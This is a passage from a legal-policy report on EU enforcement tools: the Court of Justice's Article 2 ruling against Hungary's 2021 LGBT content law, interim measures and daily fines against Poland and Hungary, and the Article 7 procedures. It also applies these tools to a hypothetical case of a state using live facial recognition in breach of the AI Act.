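It used the EU's rules on services. Under the directives on broadcasting and online commerce, the state where a company is based regulates it, and other states must in principle let its services in. Hungary's restrictions made it harder or less attractive for companies elsewhere in the EU to offer programmes, advertising and teaching to people in Hungary. A state can justify such restrictions by the need to protect children, and it has some freedom to decide which content is harmful. But Hungary treated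 any portrayal of gay or transgender people as harmful, whatever it showed. The Court held that this discriminated directly on grounds of sex and sexual orientation and violated the essence of the Charter's ban on such discrimination. No aim can justify violating the essence of a Charter right, so the Court did not have to weigh the interests of children against those of the people affected.

The Court also found breaches of the Charter rights to private and family life, freedom of expression and human dignity. According to De Groot, this was the first time it had found that a state had violated the right to dignity. The dignity finding relied partly on the law's title, which announced stricter measures against paedophiles and thereby associated gay and transgender people with them.

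The 2021 law separately violated the General Data Protection Regulation and the Charter right to data protection. It had widened access to the criminal records of people convicted of sexual offences against children. The Court accepted that such access could be lawful, but the law did not define clearly enough who could have it, and it let the people requesting the data decide for themselves whether they needed it.

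### Values as an enforceable standard

Article 2 lists values including human dignity, democracy, equality, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. According to an analysis from SIEPS, a Swedish institute for European policy studies, the Court first addressed Article 2 in a 2018 case about Portuguese judges' pay. But in that case it applied a more specific article that gave effect to the rule of law. In April 2026, the Court found for the first time that a state had breached Article 2 itself.

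Hungary had argued that the Court had no power to do this because the treaties reserve the enforcement of values to the Article 7 procedure, in which the other governments decide. The judges answered that they have general jurisdiction over the treaties and that no provision excludes Article 2 from it. Ćapeta had argued that when the treaties' drafters wanted to keep the Court out of a subject, they said so explicitly. Hungary also relied on the Union's duty to respect national identities. The Court replied that the treaty protects only national identities compatible with Article 2, and that the duties under that article are the same in every state.

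A more serious objection is that words such as "dignity" and "equality" are too general for judges to apply without reading their own politics into them. Ćapeta responded that constitutional courts routinely interpret open terms, and that the Court need only identify what a state may not do, without prescribing what it should do instead. In this case, the directives and the Charter had already given the values a more precise meaning. That is a good answer for the Hungarian law, but it would be weaker if a state had broken no specific rule.

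It also leads to Hungary's last objection, that a further finding under Article 2 was pointless if the law already breached the directives and the Charter. Ćapeta saw two uses for it. The finding identifies the common cause of the other breaches, which affects what the state must change and what the Commission must check. Without it, Hungary could have tried to correct the rules on advertising and online services one by one while keeping the idea behind them. The finding would also count in the calculation of fines if Hungary ignored the judgment. Neither effect was tested, because the government changed.

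Supporters of the ruling argue mainly that the alternative, the Article 7 procedure, had failed. Río Santos argues that politics had paralysed that procedure, and that an infringement action avoids the deadlock and can end in fines. Martín Rodríguez (2026) is more critical in *The Never-Ending Story of European Values*, which examines the constitutional problems of using Article 2 as a standard of review.

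The Court set a high threshold for the new standard: only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches of the values count, meaning breaches incompatible with the Union's identity as a common legal order. Violations of several Charter rights may point to such a breach but do not prove it. Ćapeta had proposed asking instead whether the state denied the value itself, with the number and gravity of the other breaches serving only as evidence of that. The Court accepted her conclusion, but its test is closer to that argued by the Commission, which stressed how serious, numerous and coordinated the breaches were.

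It is hard to tell from one case how high the threshold is. Río Santos identifies three features that together put the Hungarian law over the threshold: it applied the same discriminatory premise in four areas of law, that premise had no scientific basis, and the law's title was insulting. A future law might have only one or two of these features. De Groot reads the judgment as allowing the Court to find a breach of Article 2 even without a connection to other treaty provisions. But the Commission had asked for that finding only in combination with other breaches, so the Court did not need to decide whether Article 2 also covers conduct outside the scope of EU law.

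### The repeal of October 2026

A judgment in an infringement action declares that a state has broken EU law, but the state must remove the national provisions itself. According to the Court's press release, *Values of the European Union* (CJEU, 2026), the state has to comply "without delay". If it does not, the Commission can bring a second action and ask for fines.

The Commission did not need to do so. Orbán's party had lost the election nine days before the judgment. The government that had to comply had not written the law, and it wanted the EU to release about €10.4 billion in blocked funds (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). The case is therefore poor evidence that a judgment alone makes a defiant government comply.

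Even this government took almost six months to remove the provisions, which Parliament did on 13 October 2026 by 139 votes to 51. Minors had by then lived under the restrictions for more than five years. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Magyar presented the change as bringing Hungary into line with EU rules, and the Commission welcomed the deletion, according to Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026). The same package tightened the rules on media content, limited political and commercial advertising in public places and sped up decisions about babies left in hospitals.

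The vote did not undo everything that Orbán's government had done in this area. The government banned legal gender recognition for transgender people in 2020, and reports of the October vote do not mention a repeal of that ban. The April 2025 constitutional amendment that supported the Pride ban probably also still stands, since Wahl does not list its repeal among the main changes in the July 2026 constitutional reform. It is unclear whether parliament has corrected the rule on access to criminal records, which the judgment also requires.

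### How an action under Article 5 of the AI Act would differ

The legal argument against a state that defied the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition would be much simpler. Against the 2021 law, the Commission had to combine three directives, the treaty freedom to provide services, data protection law, the Charter and Article 2. The AI Act's ban is a single provision of EU law, so the Charter would apply without the Commission having to rely on internal market rules. EU legislators have also already decided most of the question of when live facial recognition is justified. Hungary had some freedom to decide what harms children, but a state that wants to use live facial recognition has only the three exceptions in Article 5(1)(h).

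Suppose a state passed a law allowing police to use live recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence. Comparing that law with Article 5 and Annex II of the AI Act would almost decide the case. The Commission would not have to show that the state had breached the Union's values under Article 2 TEU, and it would do better not to try. That claim would have to meet the high threshold, and it would probably attract the interventions and Full Court hearing that made the Hungarian case so burdensome.

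The Court can impose fines in its first judgment only when a state has failed to notify the Commission of the measures that put a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so a state that broke it would face fines only after a second action.

Establishing the facts would be the main difficulty. In 2021 the Commission could accuse Hungary within thirty days because it only had to read the law, and the findings in the judgment also concern what the legislation provided. It was unclear from Act III of 2025 whether police would match faces live. On 12 August 2025, 147 days after the Act was adopted, the office of justice commissioner Michael McGrath wrote to the Dutch ambassador to the EU that the Commission was still analysing Hungary's recent amendments and had asked for "clarifications". Political caution may explain part of the delay, but the Commission also lacked information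 that it had not needed four years earlier.

In court, the Commission has to prove the breach and cannot rely on presumptions. It has no power to search a police station or copy the logs of a face-matching system, so it has to ask the government for information. The government must answer in detail once the Commission has produced enough evidence. In *Commission v Ireland* (2005), a case about illegal waste dumps, the Court accepted that the Commission could prove a general failure from a series of individual complaints. Complaints are less likely to reveal illegal face matching than illegal dumping, because marchers cannot tell whether a police camera is connected to a database.

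A single use of live recognition at a march would also be hard to bring before the Court. The Court looks at the situation when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expires, so it will not hear a case about a breach whose effects had already ended by then. It dismissed *Commission v Italy* (1992), on a public contract, for this reason. A march lasts an afternoon, and the deadline would normally expire months later. The Commission would therefore need to challenge a law still in force or a practice that police had kept up.

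The finding on criminal records offers a partial way around this. The law let people judge for themselves whether they needed access to the records, and the Court found that enough for a breach without asking whether anyone had misused them. Hungary's face-matching rule has a similar weakness, since officers decide for themselves whether to search the register. The Commission could challenge the rule on that ground without proving when any search took place, but the judgment would then be about safeguards rather than the AI Act's ban.

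Delay would be a problem even with perfect evidence. At the pace of Case C-769/22, an action over Act III would have reached the Court in September 2026 and ended in January 2030. At twice that pace, the judgment would have come in August 2027, after three Budapest marches. Only interim measures could have stopped police from using the system before the judgment.

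## Court orders backed by fines: Poland's judges and Hungary's asylum rules

A first judgment against a state usually comes years after the breach and carries no fine. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Court of Justice can order interim measures (Article 279) and back them with a daily penalty. It can also fine a state that has ignored a judgment, in a second action under Article 260(2). The Court developed its practice on interim fines in cases against Poland under the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023. It imposed its heaviest fine for an ignored judgment on Hungary, over asylum.

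### The test for interim measures

The Commission can ask for interim measures only when it files its action or afterwards, not while it is still exchanging letters with the government. The Court's vice-president usually decides, after the state has replied in writing and sometimes after a hearing. In very urgent cases, the vice-president can issue a provisional order before hearing from the state. That order lasts until the full decision on the request.

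The applicant must meet three conditions. First, it needs a plausible case. This is a low bar, because it needs only one argument with reasonable substance, and a serious legal dispute with no obvious answer is enough. Second, it must show urgency, meaning that serious and irreparable harm would probably occur before the judgment. Third, the balance of interests must favour the order. The judge compares the damage from refusing the order if the applicant later wins with the damage from granting it if the state later wins.

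### Poland: a forest, a mine and the judges

Białowieża, on the border with Belarus, is one of the last primeval forests in lowland Europe. In 2016 Poland's environment minister approved nearly tripling the logging in part of it to fight an outbreak of bark beetles. The Commission sued in July 2017 (Case C-441/17), and the vice-president of the Court of Justice ordered a halt seven days later. There was a plausible case that Poland had not properly checked the effects on protected habitats, and the harm was irreparable because centuries-old trees cannot be replaced. Poland argued that the beetles would spread if felling stopped, but it did not show that a pause of several months would do serious damage.

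Poland kept logging, saying that it was protecting the public from falling trees. The Commission produced satellite images of the cleared areas and then asked the Court to impose a fine. Article 279 does not mention fines, and Poland objected that the Court had no power to impose one. In November 2017 the Court ruled that it did, because an interim order might otherwise be ineffective. It threatened Poland with a fine of at least €100,000 a day if the logging continued. The heavy machinery left the forest, a new minister took over in January 2018, and the Court never had to impose the fine.

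Poland also obeyed the following year, in a case about its Supreme Court (C-619/18). A new law had lowered the judges' retirement age, which removed more than a third of them at once. The vice-president ordered Poland to reinstate them, and within weeks parliament passed a law that did so, although nobody had threatened a fine.

The first open defiance concerned Turów (C-121/21), an open-pit lignite mine near the Czech border that Czech villages blamed for their falling groundwater. After Poland extended the mine's licence without an environmental assessment, the Czech Republic, rather than the Commission, sued Poland under Article 259. In May 2021 the Court's vice-president ordered mining to stop. Poland said that this would endanger its electricity supply and kept mining. The Czechs asked for a fine of €5 million a day, and the vice-president set it at €500,000. Poland was still mining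 when the two governments settled in February 2022. It paid about €45 million in compensation and the Czechs withdrew the case, so the Court never ruled on whether the mine was lawful.

In the case about disciplining judges (C-204/21), the Commission challenged a Polish law of December 2019. The law made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question whether a colleague's appointment was lawful, and it gave powers over judges to a Disciplinary Chamber whose independence was in doubt. The vice-president of the Court of Justice suspended the main provisions on 14 July 2021. On the same day, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in a related dispute that the Court had no authority to make interim orders about the Polish courts. The government left the chamber in place, and in October the vice-president fined Poland €1 million a day.

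Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 but replaced it with another and kept other provisions that the order had suspended. The vice-president therefore halved the penalty in April 2023, but did not reduce the amount that had already accrued. The penalty had reached roughly €556 million when it ended on 5 June 2023, the day the Court ruled against Poland.

| Case | Request to first order | Request for fine to decision | Daily sum | Did Poland obey? |
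|---|---|---|---|---|
| Białowieża forest | 7 days (20–27 July 2017) | 68 days (13 Sept – 20 Nov 2017) | At least €100,000, threatened | After the threat |
| Supreme Court judges | 17 days (2–19 Oct 2018) | – | – | Yes |
| Turów mine | 84 days (26 Feb – 21 May 2021) | 105 days (7 June – 20 Sept 2021) | €500,000 | No |
| Disciplining of judges | 104 days (1 April – 14 July 2021) | 50 days (7 Sept – 27 Oct 2021) | €1 million, later €500,000 | In part, after a year |

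The two orders that came within three weeks were provisional, made before Poland had replied. When the vice-president heard Poland first, the order took about three months. The Court can therefore act quickly if the applicant persuades it that even waiting for the state's reply would do damage.

The size of the fine does not explain when Poland obeyed. It gave way when threatened with a fine of €100,000 a day over logging in a forest, but ignored a fine of €500,000 a day over a mine that fed a large power station. Control of the courts was central to the government's programme, yet Poland partly retreated on it after being fined €1 million a day. It may also have been responding to the EU's decision to withhold recovery money until it replaced the disciplinary chamber for judges.

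An interim penalty also stops when the Court decides the case, even if the state has not complied, because the interim order lapses with the judgment. A state that loses then faces no daily penalty until the Commission has brought and won a second action.

### Hungary's asylum rules: fines after an ignored judgment

The Commission opened an infringement procedure over Hungary's asylum system in December 2015. On 17 December 2020, in Case C-808/18, the Court found that Hungary had restricted access to the asylum procedure, unlawfully detained applicants in transit zones on the Serbian border, and denied people the right to stay in the country while they appealed. It also found that Hungary had removed people without the safeguards that EU law requires.

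Bódog (2026), in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*, explains that under the last of these practices, police had been able since 2017 to force any foreigner without valid papers into Serbia from anywhere in Hungary. They could do this even if the person was a child, was ill, or had arrived through Romania or by plane. There was no individual examination and no appeal.

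Hungary had already closed the transit zones in May 2020, after a different ruling, but it carried out almost none of the rest. Since 2020 it had also required most asylum seekers to declare their intention at its embassy in Belgrade or Kyiv before they could apply. The Court found this rule unlawful in a separate case in 2023.

A second action has fewer steps than a first because the Commission can go to court without a reasoned opinion, after a single letter asking the state to explain how it has complied. In Hungary's case, the Commission sent the letter 174 days after the 2020 judgment and filed the new action, Case C-123/22, 257 days later. The Court ruled 843 days after that. Hungary therefore ignored the judgment for 1,274 days, about three and a half years, before any daily fine began. Requests for fines are fairly common. Eunews reports that the Commission attached them to 20 of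 its 71 referrals in 2025, though this figure would include first actions over directives that states had not put into national law.

On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million and €1 million for each further day of delay, of which €900,000 is for the asylum procedure and €100,000 for the removals. According to the press release *Hungary is ordered to pay a lump sum of 200 million euros* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), the judges found that Hungary was deliberately avoiding a common EU policy as a whole, which they called an "unprecedented and exceptionally serious" breach. By refusing to examine applications, Hungary also pushed the work and its cost onto other states. A five-judge chamber decided the case, but according to Verfassungsblog (2024) the ruling is arguably more significant than the 2020 judgment by the much larger Grand Chamber,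 partly because of the sums.

Reuters' *EU court orders Hungary to pay 200-million-euro fine over migrant policy* reported that Orbán called the decision "outrageous and unacceptable". His government kept the rules for the remaining 23 months of its term. In June 2025, a year into the fine, the European Court of Human Rights told Hungary to stop collective expulsions immediately. According to Wahl, that court also found that the embassy procedure lacked adequate safeguards.

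### What the fine has cost, and the new government's response

European Newsroom reports that the penalty has run since the day of the judgment. By 5 December 2026, it had run for 906 days and reached €906 million. The lump sum brings the total to about €1.1 billion.

Péter Magyar's government inherited the debt in May 2026 and has so far tried to end the fine without giving up most of the policy. In July, Magyar asked for the money back, according to Euronews' *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (2026). By September, the talks with Brussels had turned to two temporary laws, the embassy rule and one declaring a state of crisis due to mass migration. Both expire at the end of 2026, so the government could let them lapse without a parliamentary vote to soften the policy. Experts doubted that this would satisfy the Court, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could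 be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026).

The doubts seem justified. The crisis law lets police remove people they catch anywhere in the country. An older 2016 rule covers people they catch within eight kilometres of the border, and it does not appear to depend on the state of crisis. If that rule stays, police could still return people to Serbia without examining their cases, a practice the Court condemned in 2020.

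Magyar said in November that he wanted an agreement before the end of the year that would satisfy the judgment and protect the southern border. On 2 December Márton Hajdu, an MP from his party, expected a deal soon, while Brussels insisted on full compliance with the rulings, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). The government is confident enough of a deal to leave the fine out of next year's budget plan, Коммерсантъ's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026) reports. But the fine was still accruing in early December, seven months after the change of government. The same government removed the unlawful provisions on LGBT content within six months of that judgment, without any fine. Strict border controls are popular in Hungary across party lines, and Magyar has less reason to drop a policy he partly supports.

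### How the Commission calculates a daily penalty

The Commission proposes a sum by multiplying four numbers:

daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × capacity to pay

The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the same flat rate for every state, €3,560 a day from 12 March 2026. Seriousness runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the importance of the rule and the effects of the breach. Duration rises by 0.1 for each month between the first judgment and the Commission's decision to sue again, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3.

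The n factor, the Commission's measure of a state's capacity to pay, is the state's gross domestic product divided by the average for all member states. It is 0.31 for Hungary, 1.27 for Poland and 6.49 for Germany. Population used to count for a third of the n factor, until the Court held in 2024 that a large population does not necessarily mean a greater ability to pay. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions proposed by the Commission* (2025) therefore removed population from the calculation.

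Suppose the Court finds that a state of Hungary's size has broken Article 5 of the AI Act by running live facial recognition on demonstrators. The state carries on, and a year later the Commission decides to sue again. It rates the seriousness of the breach at 13, the value it used for Hungary's asylum rules.

| Element | Possible values | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | €3,560 | €3,560 |
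| Seriousness | 1 to 20 | 13 |
| Duration | 1 to 3 | 1.2 |
| Capacity to pay | 0.03 (Malta) to 6.49 (Germany) | 0.31 |
| **Daily penalty** | | **€17,216** |

That is about €6.3 million a year, or 66 cents for each inhabitant. The Commission would also propose a lump sum for the time since the first judgment, using a lower flat rate of €1,190 a day and no duration factor. If the second action took as long as the one against Hungary, the lump sum would be about €6.1 million. The minimum lump sum for a state of this size is €1.03 million.

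In the asylum case, the Commission used the same method with older values. It asked for a little over €16,000 a day, according to Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024), and the Court imposed 61 times as much. For the lump sum, the Commission proposed about €5,500 for each day since the 2020 judgment, with a minimum of just over €1 million. This came to about €7 million by June 2024, but the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million.

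The Court can do this because it treats the Commission's proposal only as a useful point of reference. Even with seriousness and duration at their maximum, the current formula gives €66,216 a day for Hungary, so no choice of values could have produced the Court's figure. Germany is the only state for which the formula can reach €1 million a day.

A state that defied Article 5 could be fined anywhere between €17,000 and €1 million a day, and it is hard to predict where in that range the fine would fall. Two of the Court's reasons in the asylum case would apply only weakly. Police who scan a march in their own capital do not shift costs onto other states, and they breach one prohibition rather than abandon a whole common policy. But the Court also gave weight to Hungary's failure to cooperate in good faith, and a government that openly kept using a banned system after a judgment could be faulted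 just as much for that. The government could not rule out a fine of €1 million a day, and that possibility may deter it more than the formula does.

Delay weakens the threat of fines more than uncertainty about their size does. If a first action over Act III had taken as long as the one over LGBT content, and a second as long as the one over asylum, daily fines would have started in July 2033.

The fine would go into the EU budget, not to the people whom police had scanned. In an infringement action, the Court cannot order a state to compensate individuals, as the European Commission (2022) explained to a complainant. The people scanned would have to claim damages in their own country's courts.

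### Collecting from a state that will not pay

The EU has no bailiffs to collect a fine from a member state, but it can recover the money by offset, deducting it from the large sums it pays every state for farming, regional development and other programmes. The Commission first sends the state a demand with a deadline. If the state does not pay, interest is added and the Commission deducts the debt from an upcoming payment. Liboreiro (2024) describes the deduction as automatic, and it does not require the government's consent, though the demand must come first. Hungary missed the deadline for the €200 million, and in September 2024 the Commission announced that it would deduct the money.

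Poland refused to pay in both of its cases and challenged the deductions before the General Court, the EU's lower court. In the Turów case, it argued that its settlement with the Czechs had cancelled the fine because the dispute was over. The General Court rejected this argument in May 2024. The settlement stopped the penalty from growing, but Poland still owed €68.5 million for the 137 days before it. A state that could cancel a penalty later by settling would feel little pressure to comply in the meantime. Poland appealed, so the Court of Justice has the final say on this point.

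In the case on disciplining judges, Poland argued that it had complied when it abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2022, and that the Commission should have stopped charging the penalty then. The General Court rejected this argument in February 2025. It held that only the judge who had set the penalty could change it, and that the Commission had no discretion to collect less. The vice-president of the Court of Justice had reduced the penalty in April 2023, but not for the earlier months.

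These rulings weaken Magyar's request for a refund. If a settlement does not cancel a penalty for days that have already passed, a change of government is unlikely to either.

One gap in the system is that the Commission cannot decide by itself whether a new law complies with a judgment if the Court has never examined that law. In a case about Portugal, the Court had imposed a daily fine because the country had not repealed a law on damages in public procurement. Portugal then repealed it and passed a new one. The Commission thought the new law was inadequate and kept charging the fine, but the General Court annulled its demand for payment, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2014.

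A government that wanted to keep using facial recognition could exploit this by repealing the law the Court had condemned and passing another with, say, a short compulsory delay before each search. The Commission would then probably have to bring another action to show that the new law was also unlawful, and could not collect fines over it in the meantime. The same rule may help explain the Commission's caution over Hungary's expiring migration laws. In September 2026, a spokesperson said that because the fine came from a Court judgment, Hungary and the Court would have to examine the next steps, according to ma.hu's *Uniós szóvivő* (2026).

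### Can a government treat the fine as a price?

The best-known case for this worry is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy, and the habit persisted after the centres dropped the fine. A government might likewise decide that it can afford to break EU law. A state that pays is still legally required to comply, but that requirement has no effect on a government that does not care about it.

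In its 2025 communication, the Commission states that a penalty must be higher than the benefit the state gains from the infringement. This is a sensible aim when the state saves money, such as the cost of a sewage plant, but it does not work for a policy that wins votes. Nobody can calculate the political benefit Orbán's government gained from its asylum rules, and the Commission's formula has no term for it.

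The part of the objection about wealth is weaker, because the capacity factor makes larger economies pay more. In the example above, Germany would face about €360,000 a day instead of €17,216, which is the same share of its economy. But that share is only around 0.003% of yearly output for any country. Even the €1 million a day that Hungary owes is less than 0.2% of its output, or about €38 a year per inhabitant. A government can accept that expense if it thinks the policy will help it win an election.

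A government's determination matters more. Orbán's government let the fine run for almost two years without changing the asylum rules. Offset may even have made this easier, since no minister has to approve a payment and the loss appears as EU money that never arrives. The fine gave the government's critics a figure to use, though it is doubtful that this moved many voters. In June 2026 Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026) put the cost at more than 300 billion forints and blamed Orbán's scaremongering about refugees.

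Police surveillance might be easier to deter than asylum policy. Few governments have built their support on facial recognition, and a ministry can often get much of what it wants by identifying people later, which the AI Act treats more leniently. A fine of even €17,000 a day might then be enough to deter live use. But a fine several years later would hardly deter a government that wanted to intimidate its opponents before an election.

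### Could interim measures have come before the June 2025 march?

The Commission had 102 days between the adoption of Act III and the march to finish both rounds of letters, file an action and obtain an order. Its case over Poland's Supreme Court judges shows how fast it can move. It sent the first letter on 2 July 2018, gave Poland a month to answer each of the two letters, and filed on 2 October. The provisional order followed on 19 October, 109 days after the first letter. If the Commission had written to Hungary on the day of the vote and kept that pace, the order would have arrived a week after the march.

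The Commission could have acted faster. If it had sent the first letter after thirty days, as it did over the 2021 law, allowed two weeks for each answer and taken a week for each of its own steps, it would have filed on 29 May. An order within 17 days would then have come by 15 June. Such short deadlines carry some risk. In *Commission v Belgium* (1988), the Court dismissed a case because the Commission had given Belgium only about a week and then about two weeks to reply, when it had caused the urgency itself by waiting. Here Hungary had created the urgency by passing the law overnight, three months before a known event.

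The Commission would then have had to meet the three conditions. It should have been able to make a plausible case under Article 5 of the AI Act, because whether Hungary's matching counted as "real-time" was a serious legal question without an obvious answer, which helps the applicant at the interim stage. That uncertainty made the Commission hesitate to accuse Hungary, but it would not have prevented the Commission from asking for an order.

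Urgency would have been harder to prove. The harm was irreparable, since people who stayed away out of fear could not attend the same march later, and the police would still know whom they had identified. But the Commission would also have had to show that live identification was probable. It had the text of Act III, the ministers' warnings to marchers, and EDRi's account of the system. It did not know how quickly police could connect to the register during a march, or whether they intended to. Satellite images had shown what Poland was doing in Białowieża, but the Commission would have had no comparable evidence of a database query.

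The Commission would have had a strong position on the balance of interests if it had asked for a narrow order. An order not to match marchers' faces until the following day would have left police free to film, keep order and investigate offences afterwards. Hungary could hardly have claimed that such an order would cause serious damage while also maintaining that it had no plans for live use. If Hungary had instead promised the Court not to use the system live, the vice-president might have refused the order as unnecessary, but marchers would still have had an assurance that the Commission's spokespeople could not give them.

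The Commission also had a quicker route that did not rely on the AI Act. Its case against the 2021 content law had been before the Court since December 2022, so the Commission could have asked for interim measures at any time, without sending new letters. The Pride ban depended on that law. If the Court had suspended the law, police would have lost most of their basis for banning the march, and without a ban, attending would not have been a petty offence. The face-matching rule would have stayed in force, but police would have had far less use for it against the crowd.

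Wahl records that in May 2025 several Hungarian civil society groups urged the Commission to seek interim measures in another pending case, over a 2023 law on "sovereignty protection". By 5 June, Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion had made it easy to show a plausible case against the content law. The march was still 23 days away, and the orders on Białowieża and the Polish judges had taken 7 and 17 days.

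Hungary would have objected that the Commission had tolerated the content law for almost four years, which weakens a claim of urgency. The Commission could have replied that the threat to the march was new. Hungary could also have said that the assembly ban was a separate law, passed after the case began and supported by the constitution since April. These objections are serious, but a request on this basis had a fair chance of success, and a better one than a new action under the AI Act.

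An order from the Court might not have changed what the police did, because Orbán's government could have defied it, as Poland did over Turów. The threat of a daily penalty would have added little pressure, because daily penalties only build up when a breach lasts. Even at the highest daily rate the Court has ever set, scanning a crowd on a single afternoon would have cost Hungary €1 million.

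## Article 7 against Poland and Hungary

Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state can lose its vote in the Council. People in Brussels call the article the "nuclear option" because this penalty goes further than fines or court orders to change a law. The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in 2018. The other governments have never voted on either case.

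### Three decisions and 26 votes

Under Article 7(1), the Council can find that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach" of the values in Article 2 of the treaty. One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose this. Before deciding, the Council must hear the accused government and can send it recommendations. The finding needs the support of four fifths of the states and the Parliament's consent, and it carries no penalty.

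The European Council, the summit of national leaders, can unanimously find a "serious and persistent breach" under Article 7(2). Only the Commission or one third of the member states can propose this finding, and the Parliament must consent. Article 7(3) then lets the Council suspend some of the state's rights by qualified majority, including its voting rights, but the state must still obey EU law. The treaty does not explicitly require a finding of risk first.

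Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* excludes the accused state from the vote and from the count of member states, leaving 26 of the 27.

| Decision | Votes needed | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear risk | 21 | 6, including abstentions |
| Serious and persistent breach | No vote against | 1 |
| Suspension of rights | 19, with 65% of the 26 states' population | 8, or fewer if they are large |

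A single friendly leader can protect a government by voting against sanctions. Poland and Hungary offered each other this protection. Each was barred from voting only in its own case, and Orbán promised in 2017 to veto sanctions against Poland. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested combining the two cases so that neither state could vote in either, but the treaty does not clearly allow this and nobody tried it.

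A second ally is useful to a government facing Article 7 because the first may lose an election. Hungary lost Poland's support when Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023. By then Robert Fico had returned to power in Slovakia, and in January 2024 he said he would never agree to punish a country for fighting for its sovereignty. Two allies cannot block a finding of risk, however, because that takes six governments.

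### Poland, 2017 to 2024

The Commission opened the Polish case on 20 December 2017, after almost two years of talks with the Law and Justice government. It said thirteen laws together let the ruling majority interfere with the whole court system. The Council heard Poland several times without voting.

Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023 and presented a plan for the courts in February. On 29 May 2024 the Commission withdrew its proposal, which ended the case. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, writes that the new government had brought Poland back in line with the Commission's requests on judicial independence. That overstates the change, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could still block legislation, and most of the laws behind the case remained in force. The Commission closed the case largely because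 it trusted the new government's promises.

### Hungary, 2018 to the present

The European Parliament opened the Article 7 case against Hungary on 12 September 2018 by 448 votes to 197, with 48 abstentions. It needed two thirds of the votes cast. Hungary argued before the Court of Justice that abstentions counted as votes cast, which would have left the Parliament just short of that threshold. The Court rejected the argument in 2021.

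The Council held its first hearing on Hungary a year after the Parliament's vote and its ninth on 21 October 2025. At these hearings, ministers question the government in private. For the ninth, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and other civil society groups drafted questions on thirteen subjects, including what still protected the Constitutional Court from political capture when the governing parties could fill every vacancy alone. None of the nine hearings led to recommendations.

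A state can chair the Council while its own Article 7 case is pending, as Hungary did in the second half of 2024. JURIST's *European Parliament urges Council to determine whether Hungary has breached* (2024) noted beforehand that the country in the chair sets the agenda. The seventh hearing took place six days before Hungary's presidency began, and the eighth eleven months later, on 27 May 2025.

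That eighth hearing took place a month before the Budapest Pride march, early enough for the Council to address the dispute over facial recognition. In a debate on 2 April about the new assembly law, the Council's representative had assured MEPs that ministers would keep addressing freedom of assembly under Article 7 (European Parliament, 2025). Wahl reports that LGBT rights were on the agenda for the May hearing. The Council could have recommended that Hungary keep live recognition away from the march or repeal the law.

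The Council may have been close to having the 21 votes it needed for a recommendation. On the day of the hearing, twenty governments issued a statement calling on Hungary to revise the measures, and the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025) lists them by name. Poland, which was chairing the Council, had not signed. But signing a statement commits a government to less than voting does, and the signatories asked the Commission to act if Hungary did not revise the measures. Ministers agreed only to keep the procedure open, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU to maintain Article 7 procedure over Hungary's 'rule of law breaches'* (2025).

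On 25 November 2025, the Parliament voted 415 to 193 to adopt the resolution that contains this list. It called on the EU's leaders to determine whether Hungary was in serious and persistent breach. Since the Parliament cannot propose such a determination itself, it asked the Commission and the member states to do so. Neither made the proposal before Orbán lost power.

### The attempt to close the Hungarian case

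Péter Magyar's government reported to the Council on its reforms on 26 May and 16 June 2026, but ministers did not close the case. On 18 June, Zádori (2026) reported in *Végleg lezárulhat a csörte az Európai Parlament és Magyarország között* that Magyar and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had agreed that the case could end by the autumn.

The procedure against Hungary was still open on 7 December 2026, seven months after the change of government, whereas Poland's ended after five and a half. Magyar is in a much better position to carry out reforms than Tusk was, because he has a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament and has already amended the constitution. Hungary's case has taken longer because the European Parliament opened it, and withdrawing the proposal takes a two-thirds vote there. The Commission opened the case against Poland and could withdraw its own proposal.

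Genovese puts the required majority at 480 of the European Parliament's 719 members. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), to which Magyar's party belongs, has 184. The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that Hungary is no longer breaching the EU's core values. The conservative and far-right groups, with almost 200 members, have always regarded the procedure as interference in national politics and are likely to vote with the EPP. Together they would still be about a hundred votes short. The liberals have too few members to make up the difference, so the Socialists can probably decide the outcome.

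The Socialists are using that position to press for further democratic reforms first. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the question has also become entangled in talks over the Parliament's senior posts in its mid-term reshuffle. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green MEP in charge of the file, told Genovese in September that her report should be ready in early 2027. She is working through a checklist that included repealing the restrictions on LGBT content, and Hungary's parliament voted for that repeal in October.

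### Did Article 7 fail?

Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, who led the Parliament's work on Hungary before Strik, called the procedure a "fiasco" in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Rule of law in Hungary*. She was right if the aim was to change how the two governments behaved. In Poland, Law and Justice won another election two years after the Commission opened its case. Orbán won in 2022, and in late 2025 the Parliament judged that the situation in Hungary had deteriorated gravely since 2018.

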